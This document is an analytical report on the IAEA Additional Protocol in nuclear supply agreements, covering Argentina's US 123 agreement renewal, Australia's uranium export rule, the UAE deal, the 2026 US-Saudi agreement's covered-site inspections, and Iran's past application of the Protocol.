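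Argentina's wider policy has changed under Javier Milei, who became president in December 2023 and has aligned the country closely with the United States. In September 2025 Argentina became the first Latin American country to join FIRST, an American programme that promotes small reactors abroad, as a contributing partner, according to Infobae. In 2026 officials presented the country's nuclear industry to more than fifty American companies in New York, according to The Rio Times' *Argentina Nuclear Industry Courts U.S. Investment at New York Summit*.

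Argentina's government wants its nuclear industry to earn foreign currency. It plans to bring private investors into commercial projects while the state remains responsible for regulation and safeguards, according to iProfesional's *Argentina y EEUU definen las áreas de cooperación e inversión*. The main test of this plan is the RA-10, a research reactor near Buenos Aires that should start up in 2027 and make medical isotopes for export.

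Nucleoeléctrica, the state company that runs the country's three power reactors, has also been looking for customers. In September 2026 it signed a memorandum with Romania's nuclear operator, which uses the same Canadian type of reactor (iProfesional, *Argentina exportará servicios y tecnología nuclear a Rumania*). In November it agreed to provide engineering services to Candu Energy, the Canadian company behind that design (Ámbito, *Nucleoeléctrica Argentina firmó un acuerdo con Candu Energy para exportar servicios nucleares*).

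Argentina also needs to replace its main nuclear agreement with the United States. American law requires a 123 agreement, named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act, before companies may export reactors, critical components and certain nuclear materials. The current agreement took effect on 16 October 1997 and expires on 16 October 2027. The two governments agreed at the Argentine Foreign Ministry's *Eighteenth meeting of the Joint Standing Committee* to begin talks on renewing it, and resumed the talks in Washington in February 2026.

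Reports differ on how far the talks got at the February meeting. The Argentine Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement following the 19th Meeting of the U.S.-Argentina Joint Standing Committee* (2026) says the two sides would "swiftly complete negotiations" on the text. By August, according to El Litoral, Argentine officials were saying that negotiators had finished the text at that meeting and that only the signing remained, which they hoped to arrange before the end of the year. The agreement still appears to have been unsigned in late October, when Argentine and American officials met at an IAEA conference in South Korea. Ámbito's *Argentina y Estados Unidos profundizan la cooperación nuclear* describes talks there about uranium mining, the fuel cycle and small reactors, and mentions no signing.

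It is not publicly known whether the new text mentions the Protocol, since governments do not usually publish these agreements before signing them. The joint statement of March 2026 praises IAEA safeguards and export controls, but neither it nor El Litoral's account of the draft mentions the Protocol. Diplomatic statements of this kind often avoid awkward subjects, so the omission is weak evidence either way.

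The new agreement gives Washington a chance to seek a Protocol from Argentina. The two countries signed the present agreement in February 1996, more than a year before the IAEA's Board approved the Model Protocol, so it could not have required one. American law does not require such agreements to include a Protocol, but negotiators can ask for one. Argentina wants American reactors and investment, and its government is friendlier to Washington than most of its predecessors. If the United States can't persuade Argentina, it is unlikely to persuade Brazil.

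The deadline makes it harder for the United States to insist on the Protocol. After signing, the agreement must spend 90 days of continuous session before the US Congress, and Argentina's Congress also had to approve the last one. That agreement took almost twenty months to enter into force after signature. If the governments sign the new one at the end of 2026, they will have less than ten months before the deadline. A dispute over the Protocol could leave American companies unable to sell reactors to Argentina just as its government is trying to attract them. In July the government presented a private plan for a reactor of about 300 megawatts at the Atucha site, estimated to cost 1.2 billion dollars. The Rio Times also describes the renewal as part of an American effort to counter Chinese influence over energy in Latin America, and China has not insisted on the Protocol when selling reactors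 to Pakistan.

At the 2026 review conference, Argentina defended export controls, as Washington would have wished, but would not accept the Protocol as the standard for everyone. This suggests that its alignment with Washington has not extended to the Protocol.

Signing a Protocol alone would also raise a legal question for Argentina. A Protocol adds to a state's safeguards agreement, and Argentina's agreement has three other parties, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA. The four would have to decide whether Argentina could accept new inspections without Brazil's consent, and what part ABACC would play in them. They could probably find an answer, since Euratom's members have both Protocols and a regional inspectorate. The political effect on Brazil may be harder to manage. Brazil would be the only member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group still relying on the regional exception, and it would have lost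 the partner whose agreement makes the exception look reasonable.

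## Two conditions that buyers accepted: Australian uranium and reactors for the Emirates

Argentina's nuclear agreement with Australia took effect in January 2005. Four months later Australia announced it would make the Additional Protocol a condition of selling uranium to non-nuclear-weapon states, and Argentina had no Protocol. In 2009 the United States put a similar condition into its agreement with the United Arab Emirates. Both suppliers acted without waiting for the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

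### Australia's rule

Australia had attached its own conditions to uranium exports since 1977, after a public inquiry into the Ranger mine. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Safeguards*, Canada had invented this system a few years earlier, after India used material from a Canadian research reactor in its 1974 test.

The buyer's government must sign a cooperation agreement with Australia, promising to use the uranium only for peaceful purposes and to ask Australia before passing it on, reprocessing it or enriching it to 20% or more. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO), a government body, then tracks the uranium, and any plutonium made from it, through each stage of the fuel cycle. It checks its partners' reports against shipping records and its own calculations.

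These accounts cover only Australian material. In 2004 unreported nuclear experiments came to light in South Korea, which took about a tenth of Australia's uranium that year. ASNO's *Annual Report 2004-2005* (2005) concludes that the experiments involved no Australian material, because the earlier ones took place before any had reached the country and the later ones used local uranium. Australia's accounts therefore balanced even though its customer had carried out undeclared work, which the Protocol is meant to help detect.

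Foreign minister Alexander Downer announced the new condition at the NPT review conference in May 2005, and ASNO hoped that other uranium exporters would follow. The current rule is wider, as ASNO's *Australia's Uranium Export policy* calls the Protocol a precondition for supplying "all states". The foreign ministry (DFAT)'s *Australia's Uranium Export Policies* specifies that the Protocol must be in force, whereas President Bush's 2004 proposal would have required only a signature.

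The 2005 announcement exempted the nuclear-weapon states, so it did not affect the United States, which took 38% of Australia's uranium in 2004 but did not bring its own Protocol into force until January 2009. All five nuclear-weapon states now have one, so the wider rule excludes none of them.

Australia accepts the same inspections. It was the first country to bring a Protocol into force, in December 1997, according to DFAT's *25th Anniversary of key nuclear non-proliferation agreement*. IAEA inspectors made four complementary access visits in the year to June 2005. One was to the laboratories of Silex Systems, a private company developing a classified laser enrichment method, and ASNO managed the visit so that the inspectors could do their work without compromising the technology. They found no sign of undeclared activity. The visit is a practical answer to Brazil's worry about industrial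 secrets, although a research laboratory is probably easier to screen off than a centrifuge hall.

The IAEA also asked about a patch of ground near Australia's main nuclear research centre that looked like a burial site for radioactive waste in satellite pictures. It was an old municipal sewage dump. Inspectors still came to take photographs, radiation readings and soil samples, and ASNO understood that their visit settled the matter.

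### How India qualified

Australia normally sells uranium only to members of the NPT, but in October 2012 it announced an exemption for India. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO) cites the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2008 waiver, IAEA safeguards on India's civil plants, and the separation of those plants from the military programme as grounds for the exemption. The two governments signed a cooperation agreement in 2014, and it took effect in 2015.

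Australia exempted India from its requirement that buyers belong to the NPT, and so from having to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material, but still required it to have an Additional Protocol. India met that requirement in July 2014, when its Protocol entered into force. However, India's Protocol covers only exports, so it provides almost none of the assurance that Australia introduced the requirement to get.

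Unlike India, Egypt belongs to the NPT and accepts safeguards on all its material. It has had a nuclear agreement with Australia since 1989, but it cannot buy Australian uranium under the rule because it has no Protocol. Egypt's complaint would stand even if Australia argued that its own accounting would reveal any misuse of its uranium in India, because the same accounting would cover Egypt.

The exemption has been slow to produce trade. In July 2026 the two governments signed the administrative arrangement needed for long-term commercial supply, according to Power Line's *India and Australia finalise arrangements for Australian uranium exports to India* (2026).

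### The Emirates' agreement with the United States

When the United Arab Emirates began talks with Washington, it had no reactors and had not made a final decision to build any. Officials expected the country to need 40 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2020, up from 16 at the time, and did not think the available gas would be enough. In a 2008 policy paper, the government promised to conclude an Additional Protocol and to renounce enrichment and reprocessing.

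The United States and the Emirates signed an agreement in January 2009, just before President Bush left office. They reopened the text under President Obama and signed a revised version on 21 May. The condition is in an annex called the Agreed Minute, published with the treaty in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009). Before the United States licenses any export under the agreement, the Emirates must "bring into force the Additional Protocol". They must also end their small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the detailed rules of ordinary safeguards for states with little nuclear material. President Obama told Congress that no earlier American agreement of this kind had made exports conditional on a Protocol.

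The condition still applies after the first export. Article 10 puts all the nuclear material supplied under both the safeguards agreement and the Protocol. If the Emirates materially violate that article, the United States may stop cooperating and require the return of what it has supplied, though it must pay a fair market price. The United States keeps these rights even if the agreement ends, for as long as the supplied items remain in the country and usable.

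The agreement entered into force on 17 December 2009. The following month, the Emirates announced that they had chosen the Korea Electric Power Corporation to build four reactors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*. The Emirates' Additional Protocol entered into force on 20 December 2010, while they were still preparing the site.

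### Why the Emirates agreed

The Protocol placed very little burden on the Emirates. They had no nuclear material under safeguards, no fuel cycle and almost no nuclear scientists or engineers of their own. Unlike Brazil, they had no centrifuge workshops or submarine reactor to declare. They also expected foreign companies to build and at first operate the plants, so most of the commercial secrets there would belong to others.

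The government also wanted other countries to trust it, and its policy paper proposed a model for using nuclear energy with "the full support and confidence of the international community". The UAE Embassy's *President Obama Advances US-UAE Bilateral Nuclear Energy Agreement* (2009) described the result as a "new global gold standard".

That trust mattered because the US Congress would review the agreement and could reject it. Some members worried that the Emirates' weak export controls let sensitive goods reach Iran. A bill would have required the president to certify that the controls had improved before the agreement could take effect. Stein (2009), in *U.S. – UAE Nuclear Cooperation*, nevertheless thought Congress was unlikely to reject the agreement. At a Senate hearing that October (*Senate Hearing 111-331*), a speaker cited the Protocol in the Emirates' favour and said they had signed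 it voluntarily.

In return, the United States also promised to try to ensure a reliable supply of fuel for the Emirates. At the Emirates' request, it approved in advance the transfer of used fuel to France or Britain for storage or reprocessing, so they would not have to request approval for each shipment.

### What the conditions changed

A supplier's demand can explain a state's decision only if the demand came first or the state expected it. The table compares the dates in the IAEA's list of Protocols with the dates of the two conditions.

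| State | Signed a Protocol | Brought it into force | Supplier's condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | September 1998 | September 2000 | Australia, May 2005 |
| Finland, Germany, Spain, Sweden | September 1998 | April 2004 | Australia, May 2005 |
| Japan | December 1998 | December 1999 | Australia, May 2005 |
| South Korea | June 1999 | February 2004 | Australia, May 2005 |
| Philippines | September 1997 | February 2010 | Australia, May 2005 |
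| Mexico | March 2004 | March 2011 | Australia, May 2005 |
| Argentina, Egypt | Not signed | Not in force | Australia, May 2005 |
| India | May 2009 | July 2014 | Australia, on exempting India from NPT membership in October 2012 |
| United Arab Emirates | April 2009 | December 2010 | United States, May 2009 |

The first four rows show all seven non-nuclear-weapon states that bought Australian uranium in 2004. Each had a Protocol in force more than a year before Downer's announcement, so the rule required nothing new of them. The rule also put very little of Australia's market at risk. According to ASNO's figures, the countries eligible to use Australian uranium produced about 90% of the world's nuclear energy. Among the non-nuclear-weapon states in that group, only Argentina, Mexico and Slovakia had power reactors but no Protocol in force, and their reactors made up little more than 1% of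 world capacity.

Slovakia's Protocol took effect in December 2005, only seven months after the announcement, but European Union membership is a much more likely reason than Australian uranium. Slovakia joined the collective Protocol of the EU's non-nuclear-weapon members on the same day as Estonia, which has no power reactors.

Mexico is the buyer that the rule most plausibly influenced. It held Australian material at the end of 2004, although it had taken no new uranium that year. But it had already signed its Protocol, and it took almost six more years to bring it into force. The Philippines took nearly five years and had no working power reactor to fuel. The rule may have given both governments another reason to bring their Protocols into force, but evidently not an urgent one.

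Only Argentina and Egypt had to make a completely new decision because of Australia's rule, and neither signed the Protocol. Neither was buying Australian uranium at the time, so by refusing they gave up only one of several possible suppliers. ASNO recorded in 2005 that Argentina and Brazil intended to adopt the Protocol together with ABACC, but they have not done so.

The wider record also suggests that a single supplier's rule has little effect on governments that object to the Protocol. In June 2005 ASNO listed eleven non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT that had significant nuclear activities and had not signed the Protocol. By the end of 2024 Iraq, Thailand and Vietnam had Protocols in force, and Belarus and Malaysia had signed. The other six, including Argentina, Brazil and Egypt, still had not signed. Thailand, Belarus and Malaysia signed within seven months of Downer's announcement,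 but none had an agreement to buy Australian uranium.

The American condition probably had more effect, mainly by getting the Emirates to finish what they had already promised. The clause did not produce the signature, since the Emirates announced their intention in 2008 and signed six weeks before the final agreement. But it gave them a reason to ratify, because American exports could not begin until they did. Their Protocol was in force twenty months after they signed, while Malaysia and Tunisia signed in 2005 and still had no Protocol in force nearly twenty years later.

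This reading has two problems. Kuwait and Bahrain also brought Protocols into force, in 2003 and 2011, without building reactors, so the Emirates might have ratified almost as quickly without the clause. The dates could also understate American influence. Washington had wanted to make the Protocol a condition of nuclear trade since 2004, and the Emirates published their promise at about the time they signed a preliminary memorandum with the United States. The State Department valued such memoranda partly as a chance to obtain commitments on safeguards. The Emirates may have promised the Protocol early because they knew Washington would ask for it. But the United States signed similar memoranda with Bahrain, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and Saudi Arabia never signed a Protocol.

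India's case is similarly mixed. It signed its Additional Protocol the year after the suppliers' waiver, so access to nuclear trade probably played a part. But it signed three years before Australia offered to sell it uranium, so Australia's rule can explain at most when India ratified. The rule did not lead India to accept the full Protocol.

Conditions may do more to keep states in the Protocol than to bring them in. A buyer that stopped applying it would lose access to Australian uranium, and the Emirates would risk losing American cooperation as well. This effect can't be measured from the dates when states signed, because it would show up only as states staying in the Protocol.

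Neither case tested the condition on a government with much to protect. The Emirates had nothing to hide and wanted the agreement badly. Australia's main customers had already accepted the Protocol, and the countries its rule excluded could buy uranium elsewhere. The American clause covered only American exports, and the Emirates bought their reactors from South Korea. The clause could still have affected the project if the Korean plants needed American parts or technology.

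By agreeing early, the Emirates also took the risk that a neighbour would hold out and get a better deal. The Agreed Minute therefore promises the Emirates terms no less favourable than those the United States gives any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. If a neighbour gets better terms, the Emirates may ask for consultations about amending their agreement, but the United States does not have to amend it. That promise became relevant in 2026, when Washington reached an agreement with Saudi Arabia that did not require the Protocol.

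## The 2026 United States-Saudi agreement without the Protocol

The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a memorandum on civil nuclear energy in 2008, at about the same time as Washington's memorandum with the Emirates. They did not conclude a 123 agreement until 2026, largely because Saudi Arabia refused American demands that it adopt the Additional Protocol and renounce enrichment and reprocessing. Under President Biden, nuclear cooperation became part of a larger package in which Saudi Arabia would recognise Israel and receive an American security guarantee. According to the Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the wars that followed derailed that package. President Trump revived the nuclear part in his second term and dropped both demands.

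Saudi Arabia has little for inspectors to see so far. It has one research reactor, finished but without fuel, and plans two large power reactors near the Qatari and Emirati borders. The IAEA had to ask repeatedly before the kingdom accepted full comprehensive safeguards in 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). Saudi Arabia has so few installations that it could probably make the Protocol's declarations as easily as the Emirates did. Its diplomats told the 2026 review conference that a comprehensive safeguards agreement is enough. This does not reassure other governments, because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would follow "as soon as possible".

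### The reporting law

American law allows a 123 agreement without the Protocol, but the president must first explain his decision. Under the Atomic Energy Act, he must send Congress a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement with each proposed agreement, and Congress can't begin its review until he does. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Section 1264 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2020 (Public Law 116-92, 42 U.S.C. 2153 note) restricts him from submitting that statement for certain countries. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, describes these as countries that have not signed and implemented an Additional Protocol.

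Under the section's waiver, the president can send Congress a report "describing the manner in which such agreement would advance the national security" of the United States, and submit the agreement 90 days later. Congress does not vote on the report.

If the president exempts an agreement from any of the Atomic Energy Act's nine non-proliferation criteria, one of which is comprehensive safeguards, the agreement can take effect only after Congress passes a resolution approving it. The Protocol isn't one of the nine, so the Saudi agreement takes effect unless both houses pass a resolution of disapproval and, if the president vetoes it, override the veto with two-thirds majorities. A president who leaves out the Protocol therefore needs the support of little more than a third of one house.

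As a senator, Marco Rubio wrote a bill with Edward Markey that would have required Saudi Arabia to have a Protocol in place and give up enrichment and reprocessing before any agreement. Congress did not pass it. Rubio, now secretary of state, defends an agreement without either condition. Markey is one of the two senators trying to block the agreement.

The Trump administration sent its report in November 2025, after a joint declaration with Saudi Arabia on the 18th. According to FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, the administration argued that having American companies at the core of the Saudi programme, along with safeguards involving the IAEA, would provide enough verification. The extra safeguards would apply only where sensitive American-Saudi cooperation took place. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows* reports that the administration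 also said the IAEA would have the "necessary tools to verify the absence of diversion". Ordinary safeguards already check for diversion, but the Protocol is meant mainly to reveal undeclared work.

The 90-day wait did not delay the agreement, because the administration did not submit it for another nine months. But the law did give critics early notice that the agreement would not require the Protocol.

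### Signature, a new demand and the review

On 16 July 2026 Trump formally determined that the agreement posed no unreasonable risk to American security. Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed it on 20 July. The Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, signed it on 22 July, and both governments announced it that day. A bilateral safeguards agreement accompanied it, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

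The next day Trump wrote on social media that the deal was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, the 2020 agreements through which the Emirates, Bahrain and others recognised Israel. Saudi Arabia has long said it would join only if Israel accepted a path to a Palestinian state. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, thought Trump's demand threw the agreement's future into doubt.

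The agreement Trump submitted to Congress on 24 August does not require Saudi Arabia to recognize Israel. His officials kept describing the deal as contingent on that recognition, according to ABC News' *Trump administration sends Saudi nuclear deal to Congress* (2026). The United States had thus replaced a long-standing demand about inspections with a diplomatic demand that the text does not make binding. The Emirates' agreement, by contrast, includes the Protocol condition in its text.

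Congress published the agreement, the safeguards text and an unclassified assessment from the August submission, but the administration classified two side letters and a second version of the assessment. In September, senators of both parties asked the administration to release the letters, and it refused. Merkley, a Democratic senator who has read them, says there is no reason to keep them secret. One of the letters reportedly concerns preferential treatment for American suppliers. If the letters also deal with inspections, the public text may not show everything Saudi Arabia accepted.

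In October the two governments asked the IAEA to prepare for the inspections. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the safeguards text at its November meeting, according to diplomats cited in The Times of Israel's *UN nuclear watchdog chief*. Joint nuclear work could not begin without that approval.

As of 3 December 2026 the agreement had not entered into force. According to WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*, it was due to take effect after the review period ended on 14 December, unless both houses voted to stop it. Merkley and Markey had introduced a resolution of disapproval on 15 October (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley's *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026)), and the Senate was days from voting on it. Congressional aides expected a close Senate vote, but Republicans controlled both houses until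 January and Trump could veto the resolution. Merkley said the two governments had yet to exchange some of the documents the agreement needs to take effect. This may let Trump hold out for recognition of Israel after the review ends.

Democrats won both houses in the November elections, and the two senators promised to keep seeking restrictions. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, predicts that the agreement will come into force but warns that the next Congress could make it hard to implement.

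### What "covered sites" leaves out

The safeguards text draws heavily on the Model Protocol. Saudi Arabia must give the IAEA a list of covered sites and describe each building used for joint work, including its "use, contents and activities". It must also report fuel-cycle research at those sites, related equipment manufacture, nuclear imports from the United States and its fuel-cycle plans for the next ten years. The first report is due within 180 days, as under the Protocol, and Saudi Arabia must update it every year.

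Inspectors may go to any place on a covered site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. They may take environmental samples there. They don't need a particular suspicion to ask for access, and may go simply to verify what Saudi Arabia has reported. On a covered site, the IAEA therefore gets most of what the Protocol would give it, which is a real gain over ordinary safeguards.

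The definition limits what the new text covers. It requires all conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication, reprocessing and associated research "undertaken pursuant to the Nuclear Cooperation Agreement" to take place on a covered site. Work that Saudi Arabia does alone or with another country is not covered. The IAEA can inspect such work under the ordinary agreement if it involves nuclear material in a declared plant, but the new text adds nothing to that agreement if the work involves no nuclear material or Saudi Arabia keeps it secret.

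Take again the workshop that makes centrifuge rotor tubes and has never held uranium, and put it somewhere in the kingdom.

| Where the workshop is | Under the Saudi text | Under the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| On a covered site | Inspectors may enter with 2 or 24 hours' notice | Inspectors may enter with 2 or 24 hours' notice |
| Elsewhere, making parts for the joint programme | Saudi Arabia reports the scale of manufacture, but inspectors appear to have no right to visit | Saudi Arabia reports the location and output, and inspectors may visit to resolve a question |
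| Elsewhere, making parts for a separate programme | Saudi Arabia need not report it, and inspectors have no right to visit | Saudi Arabia reports the location and output, and inspectors may visit to resolve a question |
| Hidden from the IAEA | The IAEA can only ask for a special inspection | The IAEA may ask to take samples there, and to look around if they don't settle the question |

Suppose satellite pictures lead the IAEA to suspect a hidden workshop on an industrial estate in Jeddah. Under the Protocol, the agency could ask for complementary access to take samples. If the samples didn't show what the firm was making, inspectors could ask to look inside.

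The Saudi text has a clause for unanswered questions, but it applies only when "access to a covered site does not resolve an Agency question". It would not cover a question raised by a satellite picture of a building in Jeddah that is unconnected to a covered site. Even if the IAEA linked the building to a covered site, the clause would require the United States and Saudi Arabia only to "immediately consult" with the Agency about how to resolve the matter. The IAEA would be left with the special inspection, which it has almost never used.

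In its unclassified assessment, the administration mentions reports of "an undeclared nuclear site" near al Uyaynah, on which Saudi Arabia declined to comment. It also mentions reports that China helped the kingdom build a plant to process uranium ore, which Saudi Arabia denied. The Arms Control Association has seen no evidence that Saudi Arabia has broken its treaty obligations. But a Protocol would have required it to declare any uranium mines and ore mills, and would have given inspectors a way to follow up such reports. The new agreement appears not to cover mining and milling that Saudi Arabia does on its own.

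Without a Protocol, Saudi Arabia also can't receive the IAEA's broader conclusion, however smoothly the covered-site visits go.

### Would Saudi Arabia have bought elsewhere?

The administration's defence depends heavily on what Saudi Arabia would do without the agreement. Saudi Arabia has long said that it could work with China or Russia instead, as Al-Monitor (2026) notes, and Rubio argues that the agreement keeps American adversaries from building the Saudi nuclear industry. If Russia built the reactors, the IAEA might get no more than ordinary safeguards, and the United States would have no engineers on site and no say over what the Saudis did with the fuel. Short-notice visits to covered sites are an improvement on that outcome.

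Saudi Arabia's threat to buy elsewhere is credible for reactors. It has invited bids for its first two from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies, but not from American ones. The Nuclear Suppliers Group requires only comprehensive safeguards for reactor sales, so any of those four governments could approve a sale without requiring the Additional Protocol. China already sells reactors to Pakistan on weaker terms.

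The argument is much weaker for the enrichment plant that the agreement may eventually allow, after a two-year joint study, because the group's 2011 rule calls for a Protocol or a regional arrangement before such sales. Russia and China are members, and neither has supplied enrichment technology to Saudi Arabia, although both cooperate with it on nuclear matters. Russia also has a commercial reason to hold back, because Rosatom, its state nuclear company, prefers to sell fuel for a reactor's whole lifetime. Washington could therefore have matched the competition and stayed within the guidelines by selling reactors without the Protocol but requiring it for enrichment technology.

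Competition from other suppliers doesn't fully explain why the United States dropped the condition, either. The Emirates could also have bought from other sellers in 2009, but they accepted the Protocol because they wanted American approval. Saudi Arabia seems to have judged, correctly, that Washington wanted this agreement at least as much as Riyadh did. If being able to buy elsewhere justifies dropping the condition, it will justify dropping it for most buyers with money to spend.

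American officials also expect the presence of American companies to give the United States influence. In their view, a country that depends on these companies for decades has a lot to lose by cheating, and the companies would see much of what happened in its programme. But most of the companies' staff would work on the same covered sites that inspectors can already enter. And Saudi Arabia would risk losing American supplies only if somebody found the cheating, which is harder without access to undeclared places.

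The commercial return is uncertain. The agreement runs for 30 years and could lead to reactors worth tens of billions of dollars from Westinghouse, according to The Straits Times' *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*. Saudi Arabia promises to work with "qualified suppliers", but the two governments can add any company, including foreign ones, to the list of these suppliers. The Bush administration promised similar commercial benefits from its agreement with India, but no American company has sold India a reactor since the agreement was concluded in 2008. The Cato Institute, which opposes the Saudi deal, thinks Washington is giving up its standards for virtually nothing.

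Republican senators are divided. John Cornyn of Texas calls comparisons with Iran "a false equivalency" and trusts the IAEA to notice "if there were anything different going on". His confidence is reasonable for covered sites, but much less so for the rest of the country. In November 2025 Jim Risch, who chairs the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wanted Saudi Arabia to meet the Emirates' standard, but he now says the safeguards are sufficient. John Kennedy of Louisiana doubts that the Saudis will keep to peaceful purposes, calling the idea "an adorable thought".

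### Grossi's approval

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, gave the administration its most useful support when he told reporters on 18 November that "for the specific agreement we have, it is a very satisfactory outcome". Gulf News' *US Saudi nuclear agreement 'satisfactory': IAEA* reports that he also told the Board the Agency would have access to "any sites for conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing" in Saudi Arabia. That statement is broader than the covered-site wording, and the two match only if the kingdom does all such work with American partners or declares any it does without them.

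Grossi's position makes sense for the IAEA, which cannot make a state sign a Protocol and had only ordinary safeguards in Saudi Arabia before this agreement. The two governments offered its inspectors additional rights, and refusing them would have left it with fewer. He also said that a Protocol gives more access and that "perhaps this will be the case in the future". His approval is therefore evidence that the text improves on ordinary safeguards, but he did not claim that it equals the Protocol.

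Grossi is running for UN secretary-general, and the United States can veto his candidacy, which gives him a reason to be polite about an American agreement. But his remarks are consistent with the agreement's text, so readers can assess them without relying on his impartiality.

Early critics feared that the safeguards would be purely bilateral. After the signing, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, doubted that such safeguards would reassure other countries as international inspections do. Under the published text, IAEA inspectors will carry out the visits, which addresses part of that concern, but the concern remains for places they can't visit.

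### Rejecting the agreement or repairing it

The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for limits on weapons, raises the two objections that matter most for the Protocol. One is the lack of access to undeclared sites, which the group considers especially serious in a country whose leaders have threatened to build a bomb. The other is the precedent the agreement sets for other states. *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) warns that they may now refuse the Protocol in negotiations with the United States or another supplier. The group wants Congress to disapprove the agreement or attach conditions to it.

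*Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks* (2026), from Brookings, another Washington research institute, takes a middle position, favouring approval combined with steps to reduce the risk of proliferation. A Brookings article from the Biden years similarly argued that cooperation could benefit both countries if it did not make the spread of nuclear weapons more likely. The case for this approach is that blocking the agreement would not make Saudi Arabia sign a Protocol, and would probably leave the kingdom with ordinary safeguards and a different supplier.

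Congress could act on that view by approving the agreement on condition that no American technology goes to Saudi Arabia until it has a Protocol, or by passing a separate law to the same effect. It did something similar with China, making export licences depend on a certificate that China was meeting certain non-proliferation conditions. A narrower law could require the Protocol only before any transfer of enrichment technology. Saudi Arabia could then have its reactors on the agreed terms, and would have to decide about the Protocol when it wanted enrichment technology, which rival suppliers are much less likely to sell than reactors. This looks like the most promising fix, though Trump could veto it too.

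### What other buyers can now ask for

The United States has Section 123 agreements with 51 countries that have a Protocol in force and only two that do not, according to FDD. The two are presumably Argentina and Brazil, whose agreements date from the 1990s. Washington insisted on the Protocol less often than these figures suggest, because many of the 51 adopted it for their own reasons. Still, most recent American agreements include the Protocol.

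Suppliers had made exceptions before, but Argentina and Brazil at least had ABACC, and India brought a limited Protocol into force. Saudi Arabia has no such regional arrangement, and offers instead a text that covers part of its nuclear programme.

The Saudi agreement will not change most governments' policies, since most already have a Protocol and the exception gives them no obvious reason to give it up. The precedent matters for the few holdouts with nuclear plans, which might accept more or less inspection because of it. Egypt, which has refused the Protocol for decades, might accept a covered-site text, and the IAEA would then see more there than it does now. But a government still undecided about the Protocol now has a less demanding model to propose. Argentina could also point to the Saudi terms if Washington raised the Protocol while renewing their agreement. Smaller buyers may find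 such terms hard to obtain, since few can offer contracts on the Saudi scale.

The Emirates can now request consultations with Washington under the clause in their agreement about neighbours' terms. They have applied the Protocol since 2010, so they would gain little by dropping it and would be more likely to try to renegotiate their promise not to enrich. South Korea could object for a different reason. It has had a Protocol since 2004 and is negotiating with Washington over an enrichment programme that will include no American technology, while Saudi Arabia may eventually receive American enrichment technology without a Protocol. Governments that accepted more inspection could fairly question whether they gained anything by it.

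The agreement may affect the Nuclear Suppliers Group most. The United States can hardly keep leading the effort to make the Protocol a condition of all the group's trade. Selling reactors to Saudi Arabia would not break the group's existing guidelines, but supplying an enrichment plant would be hard to reconcile with the 2011 rule. American lawyers might argue that a text approved by the IAEA's Board counts as one of the "appropriate safeguards agreements" the rule allows while a Protocol is pending. But Saudi Arabia has no Protocol pending, and on most readings the passage requires a regional arrangement. The administration's unclassified assessment did not address the conflict. If the United States supplies the plant anyway, Russia and China will be able to cite its example when they want an exception for their own customers.

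Iran is the hardest case, because the United States has been at war with it for much of 2026 and wants limits on its nuclear programme. John Barrasso, a Republican senator, warned that the Saudi agreement would make it harder to get Iran to give up enrichment. The Arms Control Association expects that it will also be harder to get Iran to accept the Protocol, since Iran has long objected to restrictions that other non-nuclear-weapon states don't face. The United States can reply that Iran's history of secret nuclear work justifies stricter inspection, which is true but unlikely to persuade Iran. Iran did apply the Protocol for five years in return for relief from sanctions, although Saudi Arabia had no Protocol, so Saudi Arabia's terms were evidently not decisive then.

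## Iran: the Protocol exchanged for sanctions relief, then suspended

Iran has applied the Additional Protocol twice without ratifying it, from December 2003 to February 2006 and from January 2016 to February 2021. The second time, it did so in return for relief from international sanctions. The United States reimposed its sanctions in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the Protocol less than three years later.

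### The first attempt, 2003 to 2006

In 2003 the IAEA learned that Iran had hidden much of its nuclear work, including experiments in enriching uranium and separating plutonium. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, said he had no proof that the work was linked to nuclear weapons, and Iran denied that it was, according to UN News' *IAEA signs accord for enhanced UN nuclear inspections in Iran* (2003). Britain, France and Germany opened negotiations, and Iran signed a Protocol on 18 December.

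Iran's parliament did not ratify the Additional Protocol, but the government agreed to act as if it were in force. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2006), Iran sent its declarations on time and gave inspectors access. In December 2004, inspectors on a complementary access visit to the site of Iran's uranium conversion plant found underground digging that Iran should have reported, as the IAEA's Pierre Goldschmidt told the Board in *Statement by Deputy Director General Goldschmidt*. Iran also let inspectors visit three military sites as an extra gesture of openness.

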